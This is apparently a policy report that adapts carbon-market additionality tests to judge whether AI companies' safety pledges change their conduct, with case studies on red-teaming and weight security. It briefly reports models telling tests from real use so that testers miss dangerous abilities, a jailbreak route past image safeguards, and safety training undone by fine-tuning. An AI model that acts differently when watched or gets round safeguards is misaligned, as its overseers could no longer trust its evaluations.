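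A sincere purchase isn't necessarily additional. If the safeguard costs $45 million, again only the sincere firm buys it, but that firm would have bought it even if nobody were watching. At $60 million, the sincere firm buys it only because of the trust it gains, so the purchase is both sincere and additional. An assessor who checks only whether the signal was costly can't tell these two cases apart.

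A firm may also accept a loss for ordinary business reasons. PCResearch pointed out that developers of carbon projects may be willing to lose money to enter a new market. An AI company might do the same with an expensive safeguard that it needs to win its first hospital or defence contracts. The measure would look unprofitable over one year but profitable over five, so the assessor has to ask how long the firm expected to wait for a return.

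A higher cost also doesn't mean more safety. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people trying to break the older classifier found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. They found one in about 198,000 attempts against the new system, roughly a quarter of the earlier rate, although the new system needed 3.5% as much extra computing. If developers earned credit for spending, a firm using the older classifier would look more committed than one using the new system, despite having weaker protection.

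### How a firm can tilt the result

Like a CDM project developer, an AI firm holds nearly all the data for this test, and if it wants credit for its pledge, it has a reason to make the measure look unprofitable. In the classifier example, the firm could change the test's result without stating any false numbers.

A measure's estimated cost depends on the price chosen for computing. The classifier uses 0.8% of the computing that serves customers. That computing costs the firm $40 million, but it is worth $240 million at the prices customers pay, which are six times the cost of serving them. The higher figure could be close to correct if the firm is short of chips and has to turn customers away to run the classifier. It is far too high if the chips would otherwise be idle or used for low-value research, so an assessor has to find out how the firm would have used them without the classifier.

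Counting ordinary product work as safety work also inflates the reported cost. Suppose the firm reports 200 safety staff at a cost of $100 million, but 160 of them train the model to follow customers' instructions. Human-feedback training is especially easy to label as either safety or product work, since it makes models both safer and more useful. UNFCCC requires a separate analysis for each part of a project that the developer could carry out without affecting the others, and gives the example of a scheme that supplies households with both efficient lighting and cooking devices. The same rule would separate the 40 people who work on the classifier from the other 160. It works less well when the same training improves both safety and usefulness.

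A firm can also choose a comparison that suits it. UNFCCC's *Summary of comments received from stakeholders on the draft Methodological tool* records a concern that developers could make a project look additional by comparing it with an unrealistic scenario. Compared only with doing nothing, the classifier would appear to pay for itself. A firm that wants credit would therefore present review and bans as its only realistic alternative, and leave out a simpler classifier that does nearly as well for $30 million.

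Internal records can expose most of these moves, particularly records from before the pledge. The part of the combined tool that deals with barriers lists board minutes, correspondence, feasibility studies and budgets as acceptable evidence. The table adapts this idea to AI.

| What the firm may do | Records that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Leave out customers that the safeguard wins | Sales presentations, customers' security questionnaires, contracts that require the safeguard |
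| Count product work as safety | Job descriptions, project plans and time records |
| Overprice computing | Internal charges for other teams, and logs showing whether chips stood idle |
| Hide a realistic alternative | The paper that managers read when they chose between options |
| Include money already spent | Dated budget approvals and invoices |
| Exaggerate the number of refusals | Traffic logs from a trial that doesn't block any answers |

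Documents written for investors are useful because the firm has the opposite incentive when it writes them. A company that tells an assessor its safeguards bring in no business may tell shareholders that customers choose it for its safety. The 2025 rules require the developer's figures to be consistent with what it showed its own managers, investors and lenders. If the prospectus presents a safeguard as a selling point, the assessor should ask why the calculation doesn't include any customers won by it. But managers who expect an assessment can write their minutes with the assessor in mind, so a document from two years before the pledge is better evidence than one from the month before.

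Getting access to the figures will be the hardest part. The UNFCCC requires a working spreadsheet with visible formulas, but lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in the published version. ALLCOT (2025), a developer of carbon projects, asked for a provision on the cost per tonne of emissions avoided to be removed, because the figure could reveal confidential information. The panel kept the provision but noted that it was optional.

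AI developers have similar commercial reasons for secrecy and some better ones, since publishing the exact settings of a weapons classifier would help people get around it. An outside auditor could read the full version while the public saw a redacted one. But an auditor can carry out the compliance checks that Illinois will require without learning what a safeguard earns. Unless a pledge gives someone access to the cost records, the assessor will have to rely on outside estimates with wide ranges. UNFCCC asks that any input with an uncertainty of more than 5% be set conservatively or included in the sensitivity analysis. Nearly every input will be that uncertain for most AI safeguards, and a firm that withholds its figures should not get the benefit of the doubt.

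## The common-practice test: do comparable firms already do it?

The common-practice test checks whether comparable firms already take a measure without having pledged to. Outsiders can observe this more easily than they can check a developer's cost figures.

The CDM's original version of the test left a lot to judgement, but since 2011 the board has had a formula for deciding when there are enough similar projects to count as common practice.

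### The formula

In UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015), the developer starts by counting the comparable plants that are not CDM projects. They must be in the same country, have an output within 50% of the proposed plant's, and have started operating before it. This number is Nall. The developer then counts how many of them use a different technology, which gives Ndiff. The share that already do what the project proposes is

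F = 1 − Ndiff/Nall

The practice is common if F is greater than 0.2 and more than three plants already follow it (Nall − Ndiff > 3).

A plant can count as "different technology" even if its machinery is the same, provided its owner decided to build it under other laws or subsidies, or its cost per unit of capacity differs by at least 20%. Suppose a country has 40 comparable wind farms outside the CDM, and 30 of them received a subsidy that has since ended. Ndiff is 30, F is 0.25, and the other ten farms went ahead under today's conditions, so building wind farms is common practice there.

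### Ten developers outside a pledge

The AI version of the test is this reference's own. Nall becomes the number of comparable developers that have not signed the pledge, and Ndiff the number of those that don't take the promised measure. Suppose ten comparable developers have not signed, and the measure is hiring outside experts to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The table shows the result under the CDM's rule and under the rule for its successor, the Paris Agreement's carbon market.

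| Developers that take the measure | F | CDM rule | Paris Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Not common | Not common |
| 2 | 0.2 | Not common | Common |
| 3 | 0.3 | Not common | Common |
| 4 | 0.4 | Common | Common |

Under the CDM's rule, a single firm in a group of ten can change the answer. If three of the ten have adopted a measure, F is 0.3, which is above the 0.2 threshold, but the measure is not common practice because the rule also requires more than three adopters. A fourth adopter would make it common practice. In any group of fewer than 20 firms, only the count matters, because four adopters are always more than a fifth of the group. A measure could therefore never count as common practice in a group of three firms, even if all three had used it for years. This hardly matters for wind farms, but it could matter for AI, where there may be only three developers that resemble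 the one making the pledge.

UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis* (2025), which contains the Paris rule, handles small groups better. It requires at least three comparable projects, and if there are fewer, the developer must search a wider area. Two adopters are then enough for a measure to count as common practice if their share reaches a threshold. In most countries that threshold can't exceed 16% if the developer counts all projects already in operation, or 20% if only recent ones count. A draft revision of July 2026 keeps these limits. Gold Standard varies its threshold with the maturity of the technology and sets it very low for new technologies.

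When two or three of the ten firms take the measure, the CDM and Paris rules give different results on whether it is common practice, so it is better to report the count, such as "three of ten", than a yes or no.

Missing information makes a verdict even less reliable. Suppose four of the ten developers take the measure, but each has a one-in-five chance of leaving no public evidence of it. The assessor would find all four only 41% of the time, and the rest of the time the CDM's rule would wrongly classify the measure as uncommon.

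A yes-or-no count also ignores how much each firm does. Suppose the ten developers put 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 expert-days into outside testing. Eight do some, so outside testing is common. Only one does at least 50 days, so a pledge of 50 days goes well beyond common practice. The median, 15 days, is a more useful starting point than F for estimating the baseline.

### Surveys of what AI companies do

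This test requires data on what companies do. The published surveys of AI companies were not designed for it, and only some of them measure that, and only in part. Others score what companies promise or what they disclose.

Wang and colleagues' survey of the 2023 White House commitments scored companies on what they disclosed, so a company that red-teamed its models without disclosing it got a zero for red-teaming. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53% in the full text and 52% in the published abstract. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, so a point does not always mean much.

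Promises were the subject of Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, they read the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They looked at nothing except the frameworks, so a company kept its points even if it broke its promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually report them. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

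Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best provisions from all 12 frameworks would score 54%. That figure helps show what is feasible, but it would be a bad baseline because no company promises all of those provisions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The July edition uses public evidence up to 3 June and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Some indicators concern conduct, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release. Others concern disclosure, and a few concern pledges, including the Seoul commitments. An assessor testing whether the Seoul pledge changed anything has to leave out the pledge indicators, because they would count joining the pledge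 as evidence of ordinary practice.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Its 2025 edition reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, although the indicators had also changed. The index measures only disclosure. IBM scored 95, but Wang and colleagues had found no published evidence that IBM red-teamed its models.

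The next table compares results for eight companies. The scales differ, so only the order within each column means anything.

| Company | Disclosures, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Promises, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Mixed evidence, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
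| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | No framework | F |

Meta is slightly ahead of Google on promises and behind it in the other two columns. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly, while Google's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". A company can word its promises cautiously and still do the work, or promise explicitly and not do it.

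The common-practice test requires the score for a single measure, not the total, and the result still depends on what counts as taking that measure. For example, only Anthropic's framework describes in detail something like an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk, though G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention a related role. Four of the 12 companies have the practice if any mention counts, which is enough to pass the CDM's threshold, but only one does if the description must be detailed, which is too few.

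### What an audit would add

An auditor could check conduct directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to non-public information, including a model's internals, how a company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

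Audits would help the common-practice test mainly by producing comparable data. If auditors used one definition of external red-teaming at every company, an assessor could count adopters without guessing whether companies that don't mention the practice follow it. The public version of an audit report may leave out sensitive details, but the assessor only needs to know whether a company takes a measure, at what level and since when. Auditors wouldn't necessarily report the starting date, so a pledge that provides for audits should require it.

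Audits would not show why a company adopted a measure. They may also change the practices they assess, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare each company with industry best practice, and companies will probably copy what auditors praise. The first round of audits would therefore be the best baseline. That round may happen soon, because the signatories of the 2026 White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Stan) are due to hire auditors by the end of the year.

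### Choosing comparable firms

An assessor can adapt the CDM's conditions for a comparable plant to AI developers. The right-hand column below is a proposal.

| Condition for a comparable plant | Condition for a comparable developer |
|---|---|
| In the same country | Sells in the same markets, under the same laws |
| Output within 50% of the project's | Its best model is no more than a year behind the best in the world |
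| Product of similar quality and use | Offers general-purpose models to outside customers |
| Same type of measure | Guards against the same danger |
| Operating before the project began | Had adopted or rejected the measure by a fixed date |
| Not in the CDM | Has signed no pledge that covers the measure |

The one-year limit comes from Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier system. A limit based on revenue or computing power would work less well, because both can double within months and few developers are within 50% of each other on either measure.

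The result of this test can depend on which firms count as peers. Seven of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published evidence of internal red-teaming. They were Nvidia and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Such evidence was therefore universal among Forum members and rare among the other ten companies. A pledge to red-team internally would seem to add little at Google but might have changed something at Salesforce or Adobe.

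But many of the ten were not really comparable to Google. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so parts of the commitments made little sense for them. A company with no frontier model has little to red-team, so we can't infer from its inaction what Google would do without a pledge.

Where comparable firms already take the measure, the assessor should look for an important difference between their circumstances and those of the firm making the pledge, as the CDM requires. If one developer tests for weapons risks because a defence ministry made it a condition of a contract, that is weak evidence of what a developer that sells only to consumers would do without a pledge. Testing done because European law requires it belongs in the legal floor.

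### When nearly every firm has signed

The last condition in the table is the hardest to meet. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' survey had signed the commitments, so excluding signatories leaves no peers for comparison. The 2026 accord raises a similar problem, because the developers with the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, or their parent companies, signed it.

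Whether to exclude a firm that signed an earlier pledge depends on what the assessor wants to know. To measure what the 2026 accord added, the assessor should include in the baseline whatever companies were already doing because of the 2023 commitments, since it would have continued without the accord. But the assessor has to exclude those companies when measuring what voluntary pledges have achieved altogether. Otherwise, practices that a successful early pledge caused would count as common practice, so later pledges would seem to add nothing and the early one would get no credit.

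The UNFCCC lets a developer leave some projects already registered with it out of the common-practice count. Those whose only financial benefit is their credits can be left out permanently. Others can be left out for only five years, after which they count as common practice. An AI version would permanently exclude signatories when the measure has no commercial value, such as a test for a danger that no customer or court makes the firm pay for. For a measure that also improves the product, the exclusion would expire, because a firm that has kept the measure for years has probably found it worth keeping. Five years is a very long time in AI, so two might be better, though no evidence supports any particular number.

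Another remedy is to compare signatories with firms that did not sign. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The best available comparison is with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. In the Future of Life Institute's index, where an A+ is 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba's cloud division 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Z.ai had not published the framework it promised either. This suggests that signing changed little at Z.ai, but three companies are too few to establish that, and the institute attributes much of their ratings to Chinese regulation. An assessor would also have to check whether Alibaba and DeepSeek made similar promises in China.

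Chinese firms face different laws and customers from American and European developers, so they are imperfect peers. A particular pledge may have non-signatories that are closer peers. Microsoft and Amazon signed the commitments of 2023 and 2024, but neither is among the six companies in the 2026 accord. If both hire safety auditors on the same schedule as the signatories, that would suggest the accord added little to auditing. This comparison will work for only a short time, because a new law could require audits of everyone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of three serious bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations.

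Firms that refuse to sign also differ from those that sign. A company that doesn't already test its models thoroughly has more reason to stay out, because signing would require it to change more. Non-signatories will then do less than the signatories would have done without the pledge, so comparing the two groups makes the pledge look more effective than it was. An assessor can allow for this by giving a range. Suppose one of four non-signatories takes a measure, and seven of eight signatories do. The low estimate of common practice is 25%, from the non-signatories alone. The high estimate is 67%, from all twelve firms, and includes any adoption the pledge caused. The rate without the pledge is probably somewhere between the two.

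A company's behaviour outside the pledge can help show what it would have done without one. The July 2023 White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. If a signatory ran the same external tests on less powerful models that the commitments didn't cover, it probably had its own reasons for testing. If it tested only the covered models, that suggests the pledge made a difference, but the evidence is weaker because less capable models are usually less dangerous and a sensible firm would test them less anyway.

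### Choosing the date

Common practice changes, so a firm that adopts a safeguard early can lose credit for it. Suppose a developer adopts an expensive safeguard in 2023 because of a pledge, and eight of its ten rivals have copied it by 2026. An assessor who counts rivals in 2026 would conclude that the safeguard is normal and the pledge added nothing. The CDM avoids this by counting only plants that were operating before the project started or before its plans were published, whichever came first. For a pledge, the equivalent date is the day before companies and officials began to negotiate it.

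For the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, the test's result depends on when adopters are counted. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. That made three adopters on the eve of the summit, but the count from a few months earlier, which was two, is more sensible to use because the coming summit may have prompted Google DeepMind to publish. By the time Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, there were twelve. Under the CDM's rule, publishing a framework was uncommon in May 2024 and is common now.

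The promise therefore passes the common-practice test for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which had no framework at the time. It adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they had already done what they promised. The pledge seems to have prompted some companies to act, but Stelling and colleagues name six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had still published nothing.

A fixed date also has a weakness, because practice might have changed without the pledge. Approaching laws in Europe and California may explain some of the nine later frameworks better than the Seoul pledge does. If a practice was already spreading, using a baseline from before the pledge credits the pledge with growth that would have happened anyway. Adoption tends to rise without help when a measure's cost is falling quickly, so UNFCCC suggests a lower threshold for such technologies. An assessor who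 has figures for several years before the pledge can extend the trend and compare later practice with it.

Safety practices can also weaken over time. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge risks relative to what their competitors' models can already do, which could gradually lower standards across the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some cite competitors. Comparing a pledge only with practice at a fixed date would miss such a decline, so the assessor should also consider what non-signatories do today.

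Under a separate CDM rule, Cames and colleagues explain, the first project in a region to use a technology automatically counts as additional, but it can earn credits for at most ten years, with no renewal. A similar rule for AI could give temporary credit to the first developer to adopt a safety measure. It would sometimes give credit wrongly, because a firm can be first for purely commercial reasons. The first developer to sell to hospitals, for example, may need a safeguard that no rival needs yet. The rule should therefore apply only if the investment test doesn't show that the measure pays for itself.

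The age of the data also matters. The UNFCCC accepts figures up to three years old, so Wang and colleagues' evidence, which ends in December 2024, would still qualify in late 2026. But the main American and European rules for frontier developers have come into force since December 2024, so the evidence is a poor guide to current practice, though it is a good record of what firms did before those rules.

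### When common practice becomes a legal standard

When all of a developer's rivals use a safeguard, the developer can also have a commercial reason to adopt it, because skipping it would make a negligence claim harder to defend against.

As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs a firm $3 million a year and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $1 billion of harm. While few developers use the safeguard, victims would have a 10% chance of winning full compensation. The safeguard then saves the firm $1 million a year in expected damages, so the firm skips it. Once most developers use it, the victims' chance rises to 50%. The safeguard now saves $5 million a year, so the firm adopts it even without a pledge. The number of rivals using a safeguard can therefore change the result of the investment test.

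If an earlier pledge led the rivals to adopt the safeguard, the pledge also led this firm to adopt it, even though the firm never signed. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss that effect, because the pledge changed both groups. A new pledge to use the same safeguard would add nothing, because the threat of lawsuits is now enough to make the firm use it.

Courts don't have to follow custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies had fitted them. A judge could likewise find that the whole AI industry takes too little care, or could accept that a safeguard most developers use is unnecessary for a particular product. An assessor should therefore not assume that a measure becomes a legal standard once 20% of firms,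 or any other share, have adopted it.

The firm's own documents are better evidence. If its lawyers advised managers before the pledge to adopt a safeguard because competitors had it and a court might ask why the firm lacked it, the safeguard belongs in the commercial baseline. Such advice is usually confidential, but insurers and customers sometimes ask about the same safeguards in insurance applications and security questionnaires, which are easier to obtain.

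## Applying the tests to red-teaming

Developers have much stronger commercial reasons for some kinds of red-teaming than for others, so an assessor has to split a red-teaming pledge into parts before running the tests. This proposal uses four:

- product testing, for offensive or wrong answers
- misuse testing, for uses that would embarrass the developer, such as making sexual images
- danger testing, for abilities that would help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack
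- outside testing with consequences, by people who can publish what they find or delay the release

Outside testers with that power could look for any of the other three kinds of fault.

### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House red-teaming clause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals of the time. Companies agreed to test these models with significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish the results, though they could withhold details of dangerous abilities.

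Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies' commitments had not specified how red-teaming findings would affect the decision to release a model. The companies also had not said whether outsiders would test the final version or only an earlier one.

Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, and the law firm Slaughter and May both assumed that the companies already tested their models before release. Diamond had reported that most of them did. The law firm also noted that the companies had given no detail about what the tests would involve or who would run them.

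### What they were already doing

Talks between the companies and the White House began in May 2023, according to Diamond, so the right baseline is what the companies were doing at the end of April.

OpenAI had done the most by then. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part before the March 2023 release. They tested whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that it sometimes cut hours from the research. OpenAI also examined hacking, bias and interactions with other systems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and the conclusion was that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI had therefore covered all five areas on the White House list before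 the talks started.

Anthropic too had begun red-teaming before it made the pledge. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the pledge, reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over the previous six months, so the work began in about January 2023. Anthropic also wrote that it had advocated for the commitments, which a company is more likely to do when it already meets them.

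Meta's evidence comes slightly later, from *Llama 2*, published days before the pledge. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described red-teaming by over 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. The tests covered nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The rounds ran for several months, so some probably came before the talks, but Touvron and colleagues don't date the weapons tests. Meta tested Llama 2 even though the pledge would not have covered it, since the model was well behind GPT-4 on standard benchmarks.

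These examples don't show that everyone was already red-teaming. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on 28 interviews with people who attacked language models, notes that formal red teams for such models "barely existed" at the time. OpenAI began using outside red-teamers only in 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2.

So at least two of the seven original signatories, and perhaps three, had started testing for biological weapons risks by April 2023. For another signatory, such as Amazon, that is two or three of six peers. The practice would be uncommon under the CDM's rule but common under the Paris Agreement rule. No peers have to be excluded for having signed the pledge, since it didn't exist yet.

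### What has changed since

Amazon is a useful case because it was not among the developers with published weapons tests in early 2023. By January 2025, Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, reported extensive in-house testing of the company's Nova models. Amazon had also worked with other companies on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for deception by models. An assessor would expect to see this if the pledge had worked, but the Brennan Center had asked what Amazon had done to meet its commitments, which encourages a company to credit the pledge with whatever it was doing. Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) similarly found that companies were doing more red-teaming, but that it was unclear whether they would have done so anyway.

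The time allowed for testing is harder to track. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after recruiting its first testers for the model. The signatories promised no minimum testing time, so a developer that cut this period to one week could still say it had kept its pledge. Even the same number of testing hours may now provide less assurance, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities.

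The access given to outside testers also varies. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes giving testers models with no safeguards, with some, or with all of them, and sometimes giving access only after release. Testing an early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but that version may behave quite differently from the one customers get. Testing after release is the most realistic but comes too late to stop the release. An assessor who learns only that "outsiders tested the model" can't tell which kind of access they had. OpenAI has published details of its red-teaming for several major models, but it chooses what to include.

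Governments now test models too. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for White House review, and that the government was pressing Meta to join. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rogue AI agents had breached companies weeks earlier, so developers may have wanted more hacking tests even without the framework.

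CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September, so outsiders can't compare it with what developers did before. The testers' independence is also in doubt, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre to answer informally to one of its own offices.

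Companies may submit to red-teaming for commercial reasons. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. How an assessor treats that motive depends on what the government is paying for. If an agency would demand test results from any supplier, the testing belongs in the commercial baseline. If the government favours companies because they joined the scheme, the gain comes from the pledge and is excluded from the investment test. If Meta was giving outsiders similar access in the months before it joined, the agreements probably added little.

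### Does the testing pay for itself?

Product testing can be very cheap. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to make its chatbots say offensive and harmful things. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic used these choices to train its models to be less harmful. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so all 38,961 attacks cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in pay, not counting staff and computing. A single medium-sized business customer could be worth more than that.

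Even so, this project wasn't simply a response to customers. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company was already giving some researchers access to Claude in 2022, before it sold the model commercially. Anthropic also gave away its red-team data, which helped its rivals. It may have been preparing a product, or its staff may have cared about the problem, but neither motive required a pledge.

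Some developers also have a weaker commercial motive for red-teaming. Mistral lets customers download and adapt its models, and it told Axios that businesses can build in whatever safety controls they require (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A developer that leaves those controls to its customers has less reason to test its models for offensive answers itself.

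Misuse testing usually makes commercial sense when people can trace the result to the developer. Before OpenAI released DALL-E 2, outside testers found that "visual synonyms" got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened them. An image generator that produced such pictures on request would have brought OpenAI bad press within days. Developers have less commercial motive to test for misuse that leaves no trace, such as help with writing a fraudulent email. Cost matters more to small companies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that they may not be equipped to run enough tests to satisfy even their own concerns about liability.

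Most of the cost of danger testing comes from acting on the results, so an assessor who counts only experts' fees will underestimate it. At an invented rate of $500 an hour, Anthropic's 150 hours of biosecurity expertise would have cost $75,000, about the same as the crowdworkers. Suppose a full set of tests costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a danger that requires safeguards costing $30 million a year. A firm that has promised only to test can keep its promise for $1 million, but a firm that intends to act on the results faces an expected first-year cost of $7 million.

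A firm gains little from testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, because it would bear very little of the harm. It has more reason to test for hacking ability, because customers can use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own software. The White House text says such capabilities might be "appropriate to include in a system". A developer that sells a model for security work will measure its hacking ability even without a pledge, though it may not test how easily criminals could misuse the model.

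Outside testing is often cheap as well. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* reports that companies sometimes compensate experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities. Ahmad and colleagues add that outsiders bring expertise the company lacks and make its results more credible. A company can get these benefits while still choosing the testers and controlling the release.

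Giving outsiders the power to delay or stop a release costs much more. Suppose a new model will raise the invented developer's annual revenue of $30 billion by 10%, or about $58 million a week. If there is a one-in-four chance that outsiders delay the release by four weeks, the expected loss is $58 million in revenue, far more than any plausible bill for the testing. Some firms might accept this for commercial reasons, because customers have more reason to trust a tester who could have stopped the release, but for most the loss of control probably outweighs that benefit.

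The verdicts below apply to the 2023 pledge. European law now requires some testing, so a similar promise made today would add less.

| Kind of testing | Does it pay for itself? | Practice by April 2023 | What the 2023 pledge added | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | Most signatories | Little or nothing | High |
| Misuse | Usually, if people can trace the misuse | Established at OpenAI, less clear elsewhere | Little | Medium |
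| Danger: hacking | Partly | At least OpenAI | Little at the leaders, perhaps something at others | Low |
| Danger: biological weapons | Probably not, if the firm acts on the results | At least OpenAI and Anthropic | Little at those two, probably something at firms such as Amazon | Low to medium |
| Outside, with consequences | Rarely | No clear case | Nothing, because the companies didn't promise it | Medium |

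So the 2023 signatories did not promise the kind of red-teaming that a pledge is most likely to add. They promised to use outside experts, which may have changed practice at companies that had never done so, but they kept control of every decision about what happened after the testing.

### Is red-teaming only a display?

A harsher criticism is that red-teaming mainly makes AI products look safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the term has no settled meaning and covers any procedure that might uncover harmful behaviour. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so good results on a sample don't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. If people can retrain the model, fewer than 100 examples may be enough to undo its safety training. On this account, companies use announcements to cover the gap between what their tests can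 show and what the public wants to hear, which helps them keep developing and selling the models.

The best reply is that red-teaming can be useful without guaranteeing safety, since its findings have changed releases. It led to stronger safeguards on DALL-E 2, and Anthropic's biosecurity tests led the company to add filters to its public model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

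That answers the charge that red-teaming is only a display, but it doesn't show that pledges are responsible. OpenAI fixed DALL-E 2 a year before the White House commitments. The 2025 safeguards came after them, but also after the companies had written their own safety frameworks and while new laws were approaching. Meta provides another early example. It held back a mid-sized version of Llama 2 because it lacked time "to sufficiently red team" it, and made that decision before the pledge. (The sacrifice was probably small, since Meta released a larger version and two smaller ones.)

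The complaint about the missing standard is harder to answer. Suppose a company hires outside testers only because it signed a pledge, gives them two days with an early version, and changes nothing afterwards. The testing is additional but almost worthless. An assessor who reports only whether a pledge added testing would still give the company credit for it.

### Records that would settle a doubtful case

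Public documents can't settle whether Amazon's pledge led to its biological testing. The most useful record would be the first budget that included the testing. If managers approved the money before May 2023, the pledge probably added nothing. If the money first appears that autumn, the assessor should read the budget request, because a customer or a more capable model may have been the reason for the spending.

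Contracts with outside testers would show when the testers started, which version they received, how many hours they had, and whether they could publish without permission. The release file matters even more, and should contain the planned release date, the findings, the changes that followed, and the actual date. Postponing a launch by two weeks to repeat a failed test is better evidence than a statement that the company takes testing seriously.

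When a company stops testing is also evidence of its motives. Touvron and colleagues tracked how many prompts each expert found per hour that produced a harmful answer. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and repair. An assessor could ask a developer for this rate for each type of harm. If the developer keeps working on insults until testers find only one every ten hours, but releases the model while they still find two useful answers about weapons every hour, it is probably testing mainly to protect its brand.

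## Applying the tests to security hardening

Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to guard a model's weights than to test for weapons risks, because a thief who copies the weights takes something the developer paid for and sells. RAND (2024), a US research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in a chip's memory, says that the model is the whole product for many providers and that a competitor with a stolen copy could wipe out their advantage.

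Business customers also give developers a commercial reason to improve security, because they want their own data to be safe. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on standards that include SOC 2, under which auditors check how a service company protects its customers' data. Encryption, strong passwords and prompt software updates protect model weights as well as customers' files. But a customer whose files stay safe loses little if someone copies the model, so customers have little reason to pay for measures that protect only the weights.

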